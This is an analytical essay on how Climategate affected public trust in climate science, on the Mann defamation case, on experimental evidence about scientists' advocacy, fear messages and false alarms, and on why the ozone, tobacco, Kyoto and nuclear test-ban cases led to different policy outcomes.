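About 13% of adults reported losing trust because of Climategate, while overall trust fell by 9 percentage points. The emails could explain the whole drop only if about 70% of these people had trusted scientists before and no longer did. That is unlikely, because among people who followed the story, 80% of conservatives reported less trust, compared with 9% of liberals, and many of those conservatives probably distrusted scientists already. A strongly individualistic outlook predicted the loss of trust even better than conservative politics did.

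The timing makes it harder still to blame the emails for the fall in belief. In October 2009, a month before the leak, the Pew Research Center reported that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming had dropped from 71% to 57% in eighteen months. Pew worded its question differently, so the exact match with the table is a coincidence, but the result suggests that most of the fall came before the leak. Leiserowitz and colleagues argue only that the affair "deepened and perhaps solidified" the decline. They also cite two polls, taken two weeks apart in late 2009, in which trust in what scientists say about the environment differed by 11 points. This is better evidence of a sudden drop, although different organisations ran the two polls.

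Several other things happened between the surveys. Unemployment rose from 6.6% to about 10%, and research at the time linked high local unemployment to less environmental concern. American newspapers cut their coverage of warming to about a third of its 2007 peak. Barack Obama became president and the House of Representatives passed a climate bill, which gave Republican voters a new reason to see the subject as a Democratic cause. Comparing surveys from before and after the emails cannot separate these influences, and a controlled experiment was impossible. The British polls don't isolate the effect of the emails either, because they were taken years apart. Ipsos MORI found that 91% of respondents thought the climate was changing in 2005, and 78% of 1,822 respondents thought so in early 2010.

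Television weather presenters are a more worrying case, since many Americans rely on them for what they know about climate. Maibach, Witte and Wilson surveyed 571 of them in early 2010 for *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*. Those who had followed the story gave climate scientists an average trust score of 2.8 and the IPCC 2.2, compared with 3.2 and 2.7 among those who had not. Presenters who already distrusted climate scientists may have been keener to follow the story, so the affair may have caused only part of the gap. The study also found that many presenters' reactions depended more on their politics than on meteorology.

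### How long it lasted

Public attention faded quickly. Anderegg and Goldsmith (2014), in *Public interest in climate change over the past decade*, used Google search data to measure it. Searches for "climategate" halved every six days, according to Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014). At that rate, the share of the peak left after *t* days is

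(1/2)^(*t*/6),

which is about 8% after 22 days. Searches for "global warming hoax" also jumped and then fell back. General interest in climate change had been declining since 2007, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Americans losing interest in global warming* reports that the affair did not change the rate of that decline.

These search figures are weak evidence about trust, because people can stop searching for a story and still remember what they concluded from it. In the surveys, the share of people who believed warming was happening had risen back to 64% by May 2011, recovering about half of its earlier drop. Trust in scientists had risen only from 74% to 76%, within the margin of error.

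Lewandowsky (2014), in *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest*, replied to Anderegg and Goldsmith that sceptical blogs were still writing about the emails, and in growing numbers, long after the public had lost interest. This fits the survey results. The affair gave committed opponents a lasting grievance but made little impression on most other people.

### Copenhagen

The UN climate summit in Copenhagen began less than three weeks after the leak and ended without a binding treaty, but it would almost certainly have failed even if the emails had never leaked. The leaders of the United States, China and other Pacific countries had accepted on 15 November, a few days before the emails spread, that a binding treaty would have to wait. The American climate bill was stuck in the Senate, and rich and developing countries disagreed over who should cut emissions and who should check the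 cuts. Satter wrote that the scandal "destabilized" the conference, and Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator argued there that the emails had shaken trust in the science. The emails may have embarrassed some delegates, but the final text still endorsed the scientific case for keeping warming below 2°C.

### Demands for scientists' papers

Politicians began demanding Mann's records well before the leak. In June 2005 Congressman Joe Barton wrote to Mann and his two co-authors asking for their data, computer code and funding history. Sherwood Boehlert, another Republican committee chairman, called Barton's investigation misguided and illegitimate. After the leak, Senator Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Jones and Mann received death threats, and Jones said he had considered suicide.

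In April 2010 Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, used a law against defrauding taxpayers to demand years of Mann's emails and documents from the University of Virginia, where Mann had once worked. Even Stephen McIntyre, Mann's most persistent critic, objected. A judge set the demand aside because Cuccinelli had not explained what the alleged fraud was, and in 2012 the state's supreme court ruled that the law did not cover the university. The university had spent nearly $600,000 on the case. A private group then asked for the emails under Virginia's open-records law and lost in 2014.

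Critics had a good claim to see the data and code behind a published graph, because they needed both to check it. Their claim to years of private correspondence was much weaker. A fraud investigation that doesn't specify the suspected fraud looks like an attempt to punish a researcher for his results.

### Mann's lawsuit

In July 2012 Rand Simberg, a blogger for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, compared Mann with Jerry Sandusky, a Penn State football coach convicted of sexually abusing children. Simberg wrote that Mann had "molested and tortured data". The commentator Mark Steyn quoted him on the website of the magazine *National Review* and called the hockey stick graph fraudulent. Mann sued both writers and both publishers for defamation. The Supreme Court declined to stop the case in 2019. Justice Samuel Alito objected because he thought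 the lawsuit threatened the freedom to criticise people harshly on public questions.

The publishers won dismissal in 2021, but the writers went to trial in January 2024. The jury had to decide whether the accusations were false and whether the writers had published them despite serious doubts about their truth. Scientific American reported that some conservatives had nevertheless announced that climate change itself was on trial. Simberg testified that he had relied on McIntyre and McKitrick's papers, hundreds of the leaked emails and a presentation by Muller, and that he had discounted the Penn State and National Science Foundation reports. On 8 February the jury found both writers liable. It awarded Mann $1 in compensation from each, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn.

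In March 2025 the trial judge, Alfred Irving, cut the punitive damages against Steyn to $5,000. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Omnibus Order on Defendants' Post-Trial Motions*, he wrote that a ratio of a million to one "raises a judicial eyebrow" and that Mann had offered no persuasive evidence of harm to his business. He let the verdict stand and refused Steyn a new trial.

Irving also penalised Mann because his lawyers had shown the jury a chart that included a figure of $9,713,924 for lost grant funding, though they had acknowledged before the trial that the correct figure was $112,000. On 22 January 2026 Irving confirmed that this was bad faith and ordered Mann to pay the two writers a total of about $28,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* quotes his view that Mann was "ultimately responsible" for the conduct of his case. It was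 a bad mistake for a scientist suing over claims that he had misused data, and his opponents used it against him. Hot Air's *Mann v. Steyn* (2026), a hostile commentary, puts the word "scientist" in quotation marks.

Mann owes far more in legal fees than he won. The court ordered him to pay about $531,000 to *National Review* and $477,350.80 to Simberg and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. *National Review* waived its fees when he dropped his appeal against it. Simberg, Steyn and Mann all filed appeals in April 2025, according to Mann (2025), *Appellant's Status Report*. The Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc* lists no ruling on them.

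### What changed in data sharing

Before the leak, Jones's unit had refused to release some of its weather-station data, partly because of agreements with the national weather services that supplied it. In June 2011 Britain's information commissioner ordered the university to hand over data that an Oxford physicist had requested. A month later the university published records from more than 5,000 stations, leaving out only 19 in Poland, whose government had refused permission.

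Mike Hulme, a climate researcher at the same university, called the leak "a game-changer" and said that his colleagues had become more open about their uncertainties. The leak probably sped up the move to open data more than it caused it, since open data were already becoming more common in other sciences. In 2017 the PAGES 2k group published 692 temperature proxy records for anyone to download, including the tree rings, ice cores and corals that critics once had to request from individual researchers. Since 2014 British law has also given researchers some protection by letting universities refuse requests for material from ongoing research projects if they plan to publish the results and the public interest doesn't favour earlier release.

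## Do advocacy and alarming messages cost scientists credibility?

Polls taken before and after the climate emails leaked could not show how much of the fall in trust the emails caused. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees which message. Most experiments on scientists who call for action or for a policy have found small effects on their credibility, some positive and some negative. The largest losses came when a scientific journal endorsed a candidate for president. Evidence on frightening messages is less direct, and the best field evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings.

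### Calls for action and for policies

In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published what is now the most cited experiment on this question. According to Jacobs's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read about a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, and then one of six Facebook posts by him. The mildest post reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. Three others described the risks, weighed two policies, or urged action without specifying any. Of the last two, one called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants and the other for more nuclear power plants. Only the call for nuclear power made Wilson less credible. The team suspected that readers thought he was using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power.

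This result is weaker than it sounds because the experiment, with about 200 readers for each post, had only about an even chance of detecting a drop of a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). One of Kotcher's co-authors adds in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that the posts only promoted an interview, which readers never saw. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

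Most of the same team then tested newspaper opinion pieces. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 Americans a piece by Wilson on one of four topics. Some versions only described a danger. Others also called for a law, either to warn people about the danger or to make a remedy compulsory. For flu, these laws would require hand-washing signs or yearly vaccination for everyone. The table shows how each call changed Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with only describing the danger. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

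| Topic | Law to warn people | Law to require a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Only compulsory vaccination clearly lowered Wilson's credibility, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Readers found the compulsory climate measure almost as controversial, but it didn't lower his credibility, so controversy alone can't explain the loss. Readers' views of his motives explained part of the effects, and those who thought he wanted to serve the public trusted him more. Many Americans doubt that real climate scientists have this motive. In a 2016 Pew survey that *There is not one public* cites, only 23% thought that concern for the public interest influenced climate research most of the time.

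In a Dutch experiment, readers even found a professor more credible when he advocated action. For *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (2026), van Sebille, Weel and colleagues gave 996 people one of two texts about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the advocacy version, the professor told readers to get rid of their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers of this version found him more credible mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to act. Few people object to garden plants, and the advocacy text was also longer and more personal, so readers may have been responding to something other than the advocacy.

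People also tend to approve of advocacy when asked about it in general. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. The survey was almost entirely online and probably overrepresented educated people in some countries. It also named no policy, so people who welcome advocacy may be imagining policies they like. In a US survey cited in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

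### Protest

Joining a protest is a more confrontational kind of advocacy. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling, either a legal march or civil disobedience that led to arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist took part, in others the scientist only endorsed the protest, and in the rest the protesters were ordinary citizens. Readers found scientists who took part no less credible than those who only endorsed the protest, but a scientist's involvement didn't reduce support for drilling.

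No version described a scientist who stayed out of the protest, so the experiment cannot show that activism does not harm credibility. Thürmer and colleagues compared activist and non-activist scientists in two experiments. In the first, 491 Americans each read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and one who gave public lectures. Participants judged the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, which Kotcher's experiment would probably not have detected. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who had engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They again rated the activist less favorably, and they also trusted the activist's field less.

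The measured losses of credibility may be larger than those in ordinary life, where few people read an activist's profile right before or after a non-activist's. The activist in the first experiment also said there was no strong divide between their research and their activism. Readers could have rated the scientist as less credible because of that statement, even if they didn't object to the rallies.

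### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half saw a summary of the endorsement, and the other half saw a notice about the journal's new design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered confidence that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and confidence that it was unbiased by 0.63. Their trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 to 0.16. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

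Trump supporters also acted on their distrust. When Zhang offered them articles about vaccines and new Covid variants, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for articles from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had, so the news probably changed their opinion of the journal. A separate study, described by its researchers in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, also found that journals' endorsements reduced trust in science, most of all among conservatives.

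Zhang measured reactions only once, in the same survey, so we don't know how long the distrust lasts. Many Trump supporters would never have heard of the endorsement outside the survey, so the real editorial probably did less damage than the survey found. *Nature* answered in 2023 that science must speak out when candidates threaten a retreat from reason, but this was an argument from principle and did not rebut Zhang's evidence.

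These experiments don't compare calls for action, calls for a specific policy and party endorsements on the same people, and their messengers range from a famous journal to a fictional man on Facebook. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. General calls for action reduce credibility little or not at all, calling for a specific policy can reduce it if the audience dislikes the policy, and endorsing a candidate reduces it a lot among the other candidate's supporters. A review by Samuel Finnerty and colleagues also found that the effects of advocacy are mostly modest and depend on the audience and the issue, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. But the experiments measure only what the public thinks, not how other scientists react. After Rowland called for an end to CFC releases, other chemists stopped inviting him to speak.

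### Frightening messages

American officials have worried about frightening the public since the 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration feared that either hysteria or complacency would leave the country unprepared for a nuclear attack. *Between complacency and panic* (Henderson, 2020) follows this language into later debates. In July 1977 President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, warned him that climate change could be catastrophic, but recommended a policy "neither complacent nor panicky", which in practice meant more research.

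In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported the best-known experiment on dire climate messages. They gave 97 Berkeley students a news article on global warming that ended with either its terrible consequences or possible solutions. After the dire ending, students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming. The hopeful ending made students less sceptical. In a second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences suggesting that the world was either just or unjust, then watched frightening videos about warming. Those given the "just" sentences became more sceptical. Feinberg and Willer argue that people who expect life to be fair find it easier to reject the science than to accept that innocent people will suffer. The idea is plausible, but the samples are very small for detecting an effect that depends on both the message and the reader's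 beliefs.

Larger studies give less reason to expect a backlash. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people, mostly from health research. Frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations, and the researchers found no circumstances in which such messages backfired.

In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and an international team reported testing eleven climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The frightening message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12%, more than any other. Belief in climate change rose most, by 2.3%, when the team made the problem seem close to home. Support for climate policies rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. The team also offered to plant trees for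 people who completed a tedious task. None of the eleven increased the number of trees planted, and several, including the frightening message, reduced it.

These three studies show that fear can change what people believe and do, but none of them measured trust in scientists.

### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop listening if they mention it. Experiments suggest they can usually give a numerical range without losing much trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges around figures such as the unemployment rate made the figures seem less certain, but barely reduced trust in them or in their source. Saying in words that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust somewhat more.

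Trust also depends on which part of the range people see. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a national sample of Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Adding both the best and the worst case to the most likely figure increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. This is some evidence against Sagan's choice in *Parade* to give readers only the colder end of his temperature range. The gain from showing both cases disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full damage impossible to calculate.

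In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on communicating scientific uncertainty. They found that reports of disagreement among experts usually had negative effects, while ranges and margins of error rarely did. It therefore made strategic sense for tobacco companies to advertise disagreement among scientists.

Scientists risk more credibility by admitting their values than by giving a range. *Values in environmental research* reports experiments featuring a fictional scientist who assessed the plastics chemical BPA. The experiments gave preliminary evidence that acknowledging values can reduce a scientist's credibility, though the effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them.

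### Counting false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner found only four false alarms when they checked critics of regulation's frequent claim that scientists have raised many. For their 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, they searched publications for hazards that somebody had called a false alarm, and found 88. They accepted a case only if a government had taken precautionary action and later evidence showed that the action had been unnecessary. The four they accepted were the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. They classed most of the others as real risks, unsettled questions, alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases in which the remedy created risks of its own.

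One objection is that Tickner had long argued for precaution, and a coder who disliked regulation would probably have classified some of the unsettled cases as false alarms. The definition of a false alarm matters at least as much. It would exclude Sagan's mistaken warning about smoke from Kuwait, because that warning led to no regulation.

Hansen and Tickner accepted four of the 88 accusations of false alarm, but that share is not an error rate for scientists' warnings. Calculating an error rate would require a full list of past warnings, which nobody has, and people have forgotten many of the ones that came to nothing. The study is a good answer to critics who list false alarms, since it took its cases from such claims, but it is weak evidence of how often scientists are wrong.

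A low rate of false alarms would not necessarily be a good sign. It can be reasonable to act on a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, and about 99 in 100 such alarms will be false even if everyone judges the odds correctly.

### Do people stop listening?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good test of whether false alarms make people stop responding to warnings. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more. They adjusted for other differences between places and storms, but such adjustments are never complete.

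Survey evidence is less worrying. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and reported in 2019 that respondents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people there took shelter. The casualty figures deserve more weight because people may misreport what they do in a storm, but the two results together make it doubtful that false alarms have a large effect.

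Stating probabilities may also help. In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They followed advice on salting less often after many false alarms, and more often when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

Tornado warnings are a poor guide to warnings about catastrophes. People learn within an hour whether the tornado came, and may hear another warning the same month. A climate warning takes decades to check, and many people who remember the previous warning heard it from a different scientist about a different danger.

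### Warnings that people heeded

If people act on a warning and no disaster comes, either the danger was not real or the action worked. Let *q* be the probability, before anyone acts, that the danger is real. Suppose that a real danger would certainly cause a disaster unless someone acted, and let *e* be the probability that the action prevents it. Once no disaster has come, the probability that the danger was real is

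*qe* / (*qe* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose *q* was 0.5 and no disaster occurred. If the action was 95% likely to work, the probability that the warning was correct falls only to 0.49, so the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence against it. If the action had only a 10% chance of working, the probability falls to 0.09, and the warning was probably false. The conclusion therefore depends on how much the action could have achieved. Ehrlich declared that no programme could prevent the famines he forecast, which sets *e* at zero, so their absence counts fully against his forecast.

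Places that ignored the warning can also help show whether precautions prevented the predicted harm. In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people. It stopped that December after some recipients developed a paralysing illness. The expected epidemic never came, even in countries that vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine was not the reason.

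This comparison is harder for the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Countries such as Italy did much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But these countries used much of the same software, which its suppliers had already repaired, so they don't show what would have happened without the warning.

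The best evidence comes from measuring the steps between the cause and the disaster. Aircraft measured chlorine destroying ozone before the Montreal Protocol could have had any effect, so nobody has to infer the danger to the ozone layer from the absence of a catastrophe. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that uncontrolled growth in CFCs would have destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. That figure depends on a model, but later measurements have confirmed much of the chemistry behind it.

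Scientists can make a warning that people act on easier to judge by publishing in advance what they expect with and without action. Before the Montreal Protocol, for example, ozone modellers projected ozone losses both for a freeze on CFC emissions and for continued growth.

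## Why did some findings produce lasting policy while others stalled?

Clear projections helped the negotiators at Montreal, but strong evidence has been neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting policy. China limited couples to one child because of a population target that no calculation could justify, and the United States repealed its climate rules after the evidence behind them had grown stronger. The table compares one central decision from each case and adds the 1963 ban on nuclear tests as a check. The second column gives what specialists could reasonably claim at the time.

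| Case and decision | Certainty then | Harm observed | Cost of acting | Substitutes | Who paid | Organised opposition | Standing assessment body | Policy after ten years; today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco: US warning labels, 1965 | High for lung cancer in men | Yes, in death records | Low for labels, high for less smoking | Few | Cigarette companies, smokers | Very strong | Surgeon General's reports, from 1964 | In force; in force |
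| Population: China's one-child policy, 1980 | Low | Poverty, but not the forecast disaster | Very high | Two-child limit with later marriage | Parents, especially women | None allowed | None | In force; ended 2015 |
| Ozone: Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Moderate | Ozone hole, cause unproven | Low | Ready for sprays, in development for other uses | Chemical companies and their customers | Strong, then divided | Expert panels, from 1988 | In force and stricter; in force |
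| Nuclear winter: US response, 1985 | Low | No | High, in officials' view | None agreed | Armed forces | The Pentagon | None until 2025 | None; none |
| Climate: Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Moderate on the cause, low on the damage | Warming, but little clear damage | High | Few at the scale needed | Energy producers and users | Very strong | IPCC, from 1988 | In force without the US; limits expired 2020 |
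| Fallout: Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Low for small doses | Strontium-90 in teeth, but no identifiable illness | Low | Underground tests | Weapons programmes | Moderate | UN radiation committee, from 1955 | In force; in force |

### Agreement among experts

One explanation is the influence of networks of specialists, which Haas called epistemic communities in the introduction to a 1992 journal issue on knowledge and power. Members may come from several disciplines, but by definition they share an understanding of how a problem works and a view of what should be done about it, which makes them policy-motivated.

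Haas's main example was ozone. For *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he drew on more than 35 interviews and on official files. He found that the ozone scientists and their allies in government had persuaded individual officials and taken over some decision-making channels. Above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the choices open to everyone else. The account fits what happened, although people interviewed about a success they took part in tend to remember their own role as decisive.

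Haas's explanation fits climate worst. The IPCC has organised expert agreement for longer and on a larger scale than the ozone scientists had before Montreal, but has achieved much less. China poses a different problem. Song Jian's group shared a method and a goal and had access to the leadership, so Haas could call it an epistemic community too. But his explanation would then depend on access, regardless of whether most of the relevant experts agree or are right.

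### What the main powers stood to gain

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compared the Montreal Protocol on ozone with the Kyoto Protocol, in which industrial countries promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–12. Sunstein, a law professor, argued that the American position determined whether each treaty succeeded, and that this position was based on a rough sense of each treaty's costs and benefits for Americans.

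The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, the estimated benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. For Kyoto, Sunstein used work by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, which implied American benefits of $12 billion and costs of $325 billion. He put the benefits at roughly zero if the United States cut its emissions alone. By his figures, the world as a whole would gain about $900 billion on net from Montreal and lose between $119 billion and $242 billion from Kyoto.

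These numbers come from studies with different methods. The EPA also wanted the treaty, and its total depends on valuing skin cancer deaths avoided as late as 2165. Still, the EPA put the treaty's benefits at about 170 times its costs, while Kyoto's estimated costs were 27 times its benefits, and differences in method probably can't explain the whole gap. Kyoto's ratio was so poor partly because the agreement put no limits on China, India or other developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

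Sunstein has direct evidence that cost-benefit analysis mattered for ozone, because a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped end the dispute inside the Reagan administration. He doesn't assume that senators read the figures themselves. Party explains less of the difference between ozone and climate policy than one might expect. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone under a Republican president. Ten years later, under a Democratic president, it voted unanimously against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

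The argument fits the two treaties it was based on better than it fits tobacco, its weakest case. Smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, and a warning label cost almost nothing, yet Congress passed only a weak law. The companies stood to lose a great deal, while the people who would benefit were scattered and most did not know they would. A national total does not show how gains and losses are distributed.

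Other critics thought Sunstein made ozone depletion and climate change look too similar. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that far more human activities cause climate change, so the remedies have to reach much further. CFCs were a few chemicals with replacements on the way. According to an essay in Asterisk, fossil fuels supplied about 90% of the world's primary energy in 1990. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, pointed out that emissions trading could make cuts cheaper but would hardly change which countries benefit from them.

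### Treaties that enforce themselves

Even a country that gains from a treaty may gain more by letting others do the work. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, comply, and make deep emissions cuts. Meeting one or two of these conditions is easy. Almost every country joined the 1992 climate convention and complied with it perfectly, because it required no cuts.

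In Barrett's view, Kyoto met none of the three conditions. The United States did not join. Russia agreed to keep its emissions from rising above their 1990 level, but they had already fallen more than a quarter below it, so Russia had permits to sell. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25% above it, and Canada later withdrew. A second round of limits took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

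Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty*, credits the Montreal Protocol with doing more against greenhouse gases than the Kyoto Protocol did. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a reason to join, but they are hard to copy for climate. A customs officer can identify a drum of CFCs, but two identical steel bars may have caused very different emissions, depending on how each mill got its electricity. Barrett therefore recommended separate agreements for separate gases and industries, each enforced in whatever way suits it. The Montreal Protocol's later amendment on HFCs is one such agreement.

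Treaty design is a good explanation for why the ozone findings produced lasting policy, but it explains little about tobacco, where the main measures were national laws that each government could pass without the others' cooperation.

### Finding out what a remedy costs

Governments badly misjudged the cost of cutting CFCs before they acted, although Sunstein treats the cost of acting as roughly known in advance. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Within about 15 years of the Montreal Protocol, the world had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%.

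Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone treaty, explains in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the people who know how to replace a chemical work for the companies that use it, and those companies have no interest in helping a regulator restrict them. The 1987 treaty changed that, because companies facing a 50% cut needed solutions quickly. A new technology panel organised its work by use, such as refrigerants, solvents and foams, and filled its groups with engineers from rival firms. The engineers gained early knowledge of the market and help with their own problems, and they knew enough to catch one another's exaggerations. The panel repeatedly reported that cuts could go further and faster than governments had believed, and it was usually right or slightly too cautious.

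So the binding target came before good information about costs. This sequence explains the tightening of the ozone treaty better than its adoption. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that regulation forced some innovation but thinks most accounts neglect the power companies had through their control of technology. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* goes further, arguing that progress on alternatives well before 1987 made the treaty possible. DuPont's behaviour suggests that regulation and technology influenced each other, since the company searched less for substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and accepted international limits once substitutes looked feasible.

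Parson's approach would have worked badly for tobacco. Many companies that used CFCs could make the same refrigerator or circuit board without them, but cigarette companies had no harmless product to sell in place of cigarettes. The response to nuclear winter research, however, illustrates the failure Parson describes. When Congress asked the Pentagon what the findings implied for strategy, the Pentagon defended its existing strategy.

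### When more research deepens the dispute

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, doubts that better information does much to settle disputes. Nature is complicated enough that every side can find sound facts to support its position, and scientists from different disciplines notice different facts. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".

The American government planned to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where safety depended partly on how fast water seeps through the rock. For more than a decade, studies for the Department of Energy put the rate at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, low enough to meet the safety standard. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the department then dug a tunnel and found isotopes from atmospheric bomb tests 300 metres down, which meant some water had travelled that far in under 50 years. Seven outside experts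 then put the rate at 1 to 30 millimetres a year, and later attempts to repeat the isotope analysis gave inconsistent results, so the uncertainty was larger after twenty years of work than before.

The American climate dispute fits Sarewitz's argument best. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) observed that the controversy was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government research. His argument holds up less well on the science itself. He noted that estimates of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for over two decades, and that studies outside the IPCC were widening the range. In 2021, however, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. Research reduced the uncertainty during the political dispute but did not end the dispute.

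Ozone is the hardest case for Sarewitz, because DuPont changed its position within three weeks of new measurements. He treats it as an apparent exception, with a single chemical culprit, substitutes in development and diplomats who were already willing to act. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that research can help end a dispute when the remedy is cheap. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments fund more research on subjects that people are already fighting about. Large research budgets and bitter disputes would therefore tend to appear together even if the research did no harm.

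He suggests a "quiet period" in which anyone who makes a scientific claim in a deadlocked public debate must also declare the values and interests behind it. Such disclosure would have helped readers of the tobacco industry's reviews of passive smoking. But drawing attention away from the evidence on smoking in 1954 would mostly have helped the companies.

### Fallout as a check

Open-air nuclear tests scattered radioactive strontium-90 over pastures. The body handles strontium much as it handles calcium, so the isotope passed through cows' milk into children's bones and teeth. In 1958 a St. Louis citizens' group co-founded by the biologist Barry Commoner began collecting baby teeth with scientists from local universities. Families eventually sent in about 300,000. The first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in children born during the early 1950s. The survey measured exposure,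 not illness, so it could not settle whether Linus Pauling or Edward Teller was right about the harm from small doses.

Pauling had meanwhile organised a petition to end nuclear testing, which he gave to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. The petition was good evidence that many scientists were worried, but not about the doses, since few of the signers can have studied radiation and health.

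In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the three countries could not agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and their combined arsenals kept growing for two decades. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But strontium-90 in children's teeth fell, as the parents in St. Louis had wanted. Weart calls the outcome a partial success for all, since the negotiations also improved relations between the superpowers.

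Expert agreement cannot explain this treaty, because the experts disagreed publicly and along political lines. The availability of an acceptable substitute explains it much better, since the weapons laboratories could move to underground testing, much as manufacturers could switch to pump sprays. The treaty also fits Sarewitz's view, because governments settled the policy before the scientific dispute was resolved. It can be reconciled with Barrett's view, even though it contains no trade penalties and two nuclear powers stayed out, because the United States and the Soviet Union could each detect the other's atmospheric tests and respond with their own. That threat was credible because both had resumed testing in 1961, after an informal pause broke down.

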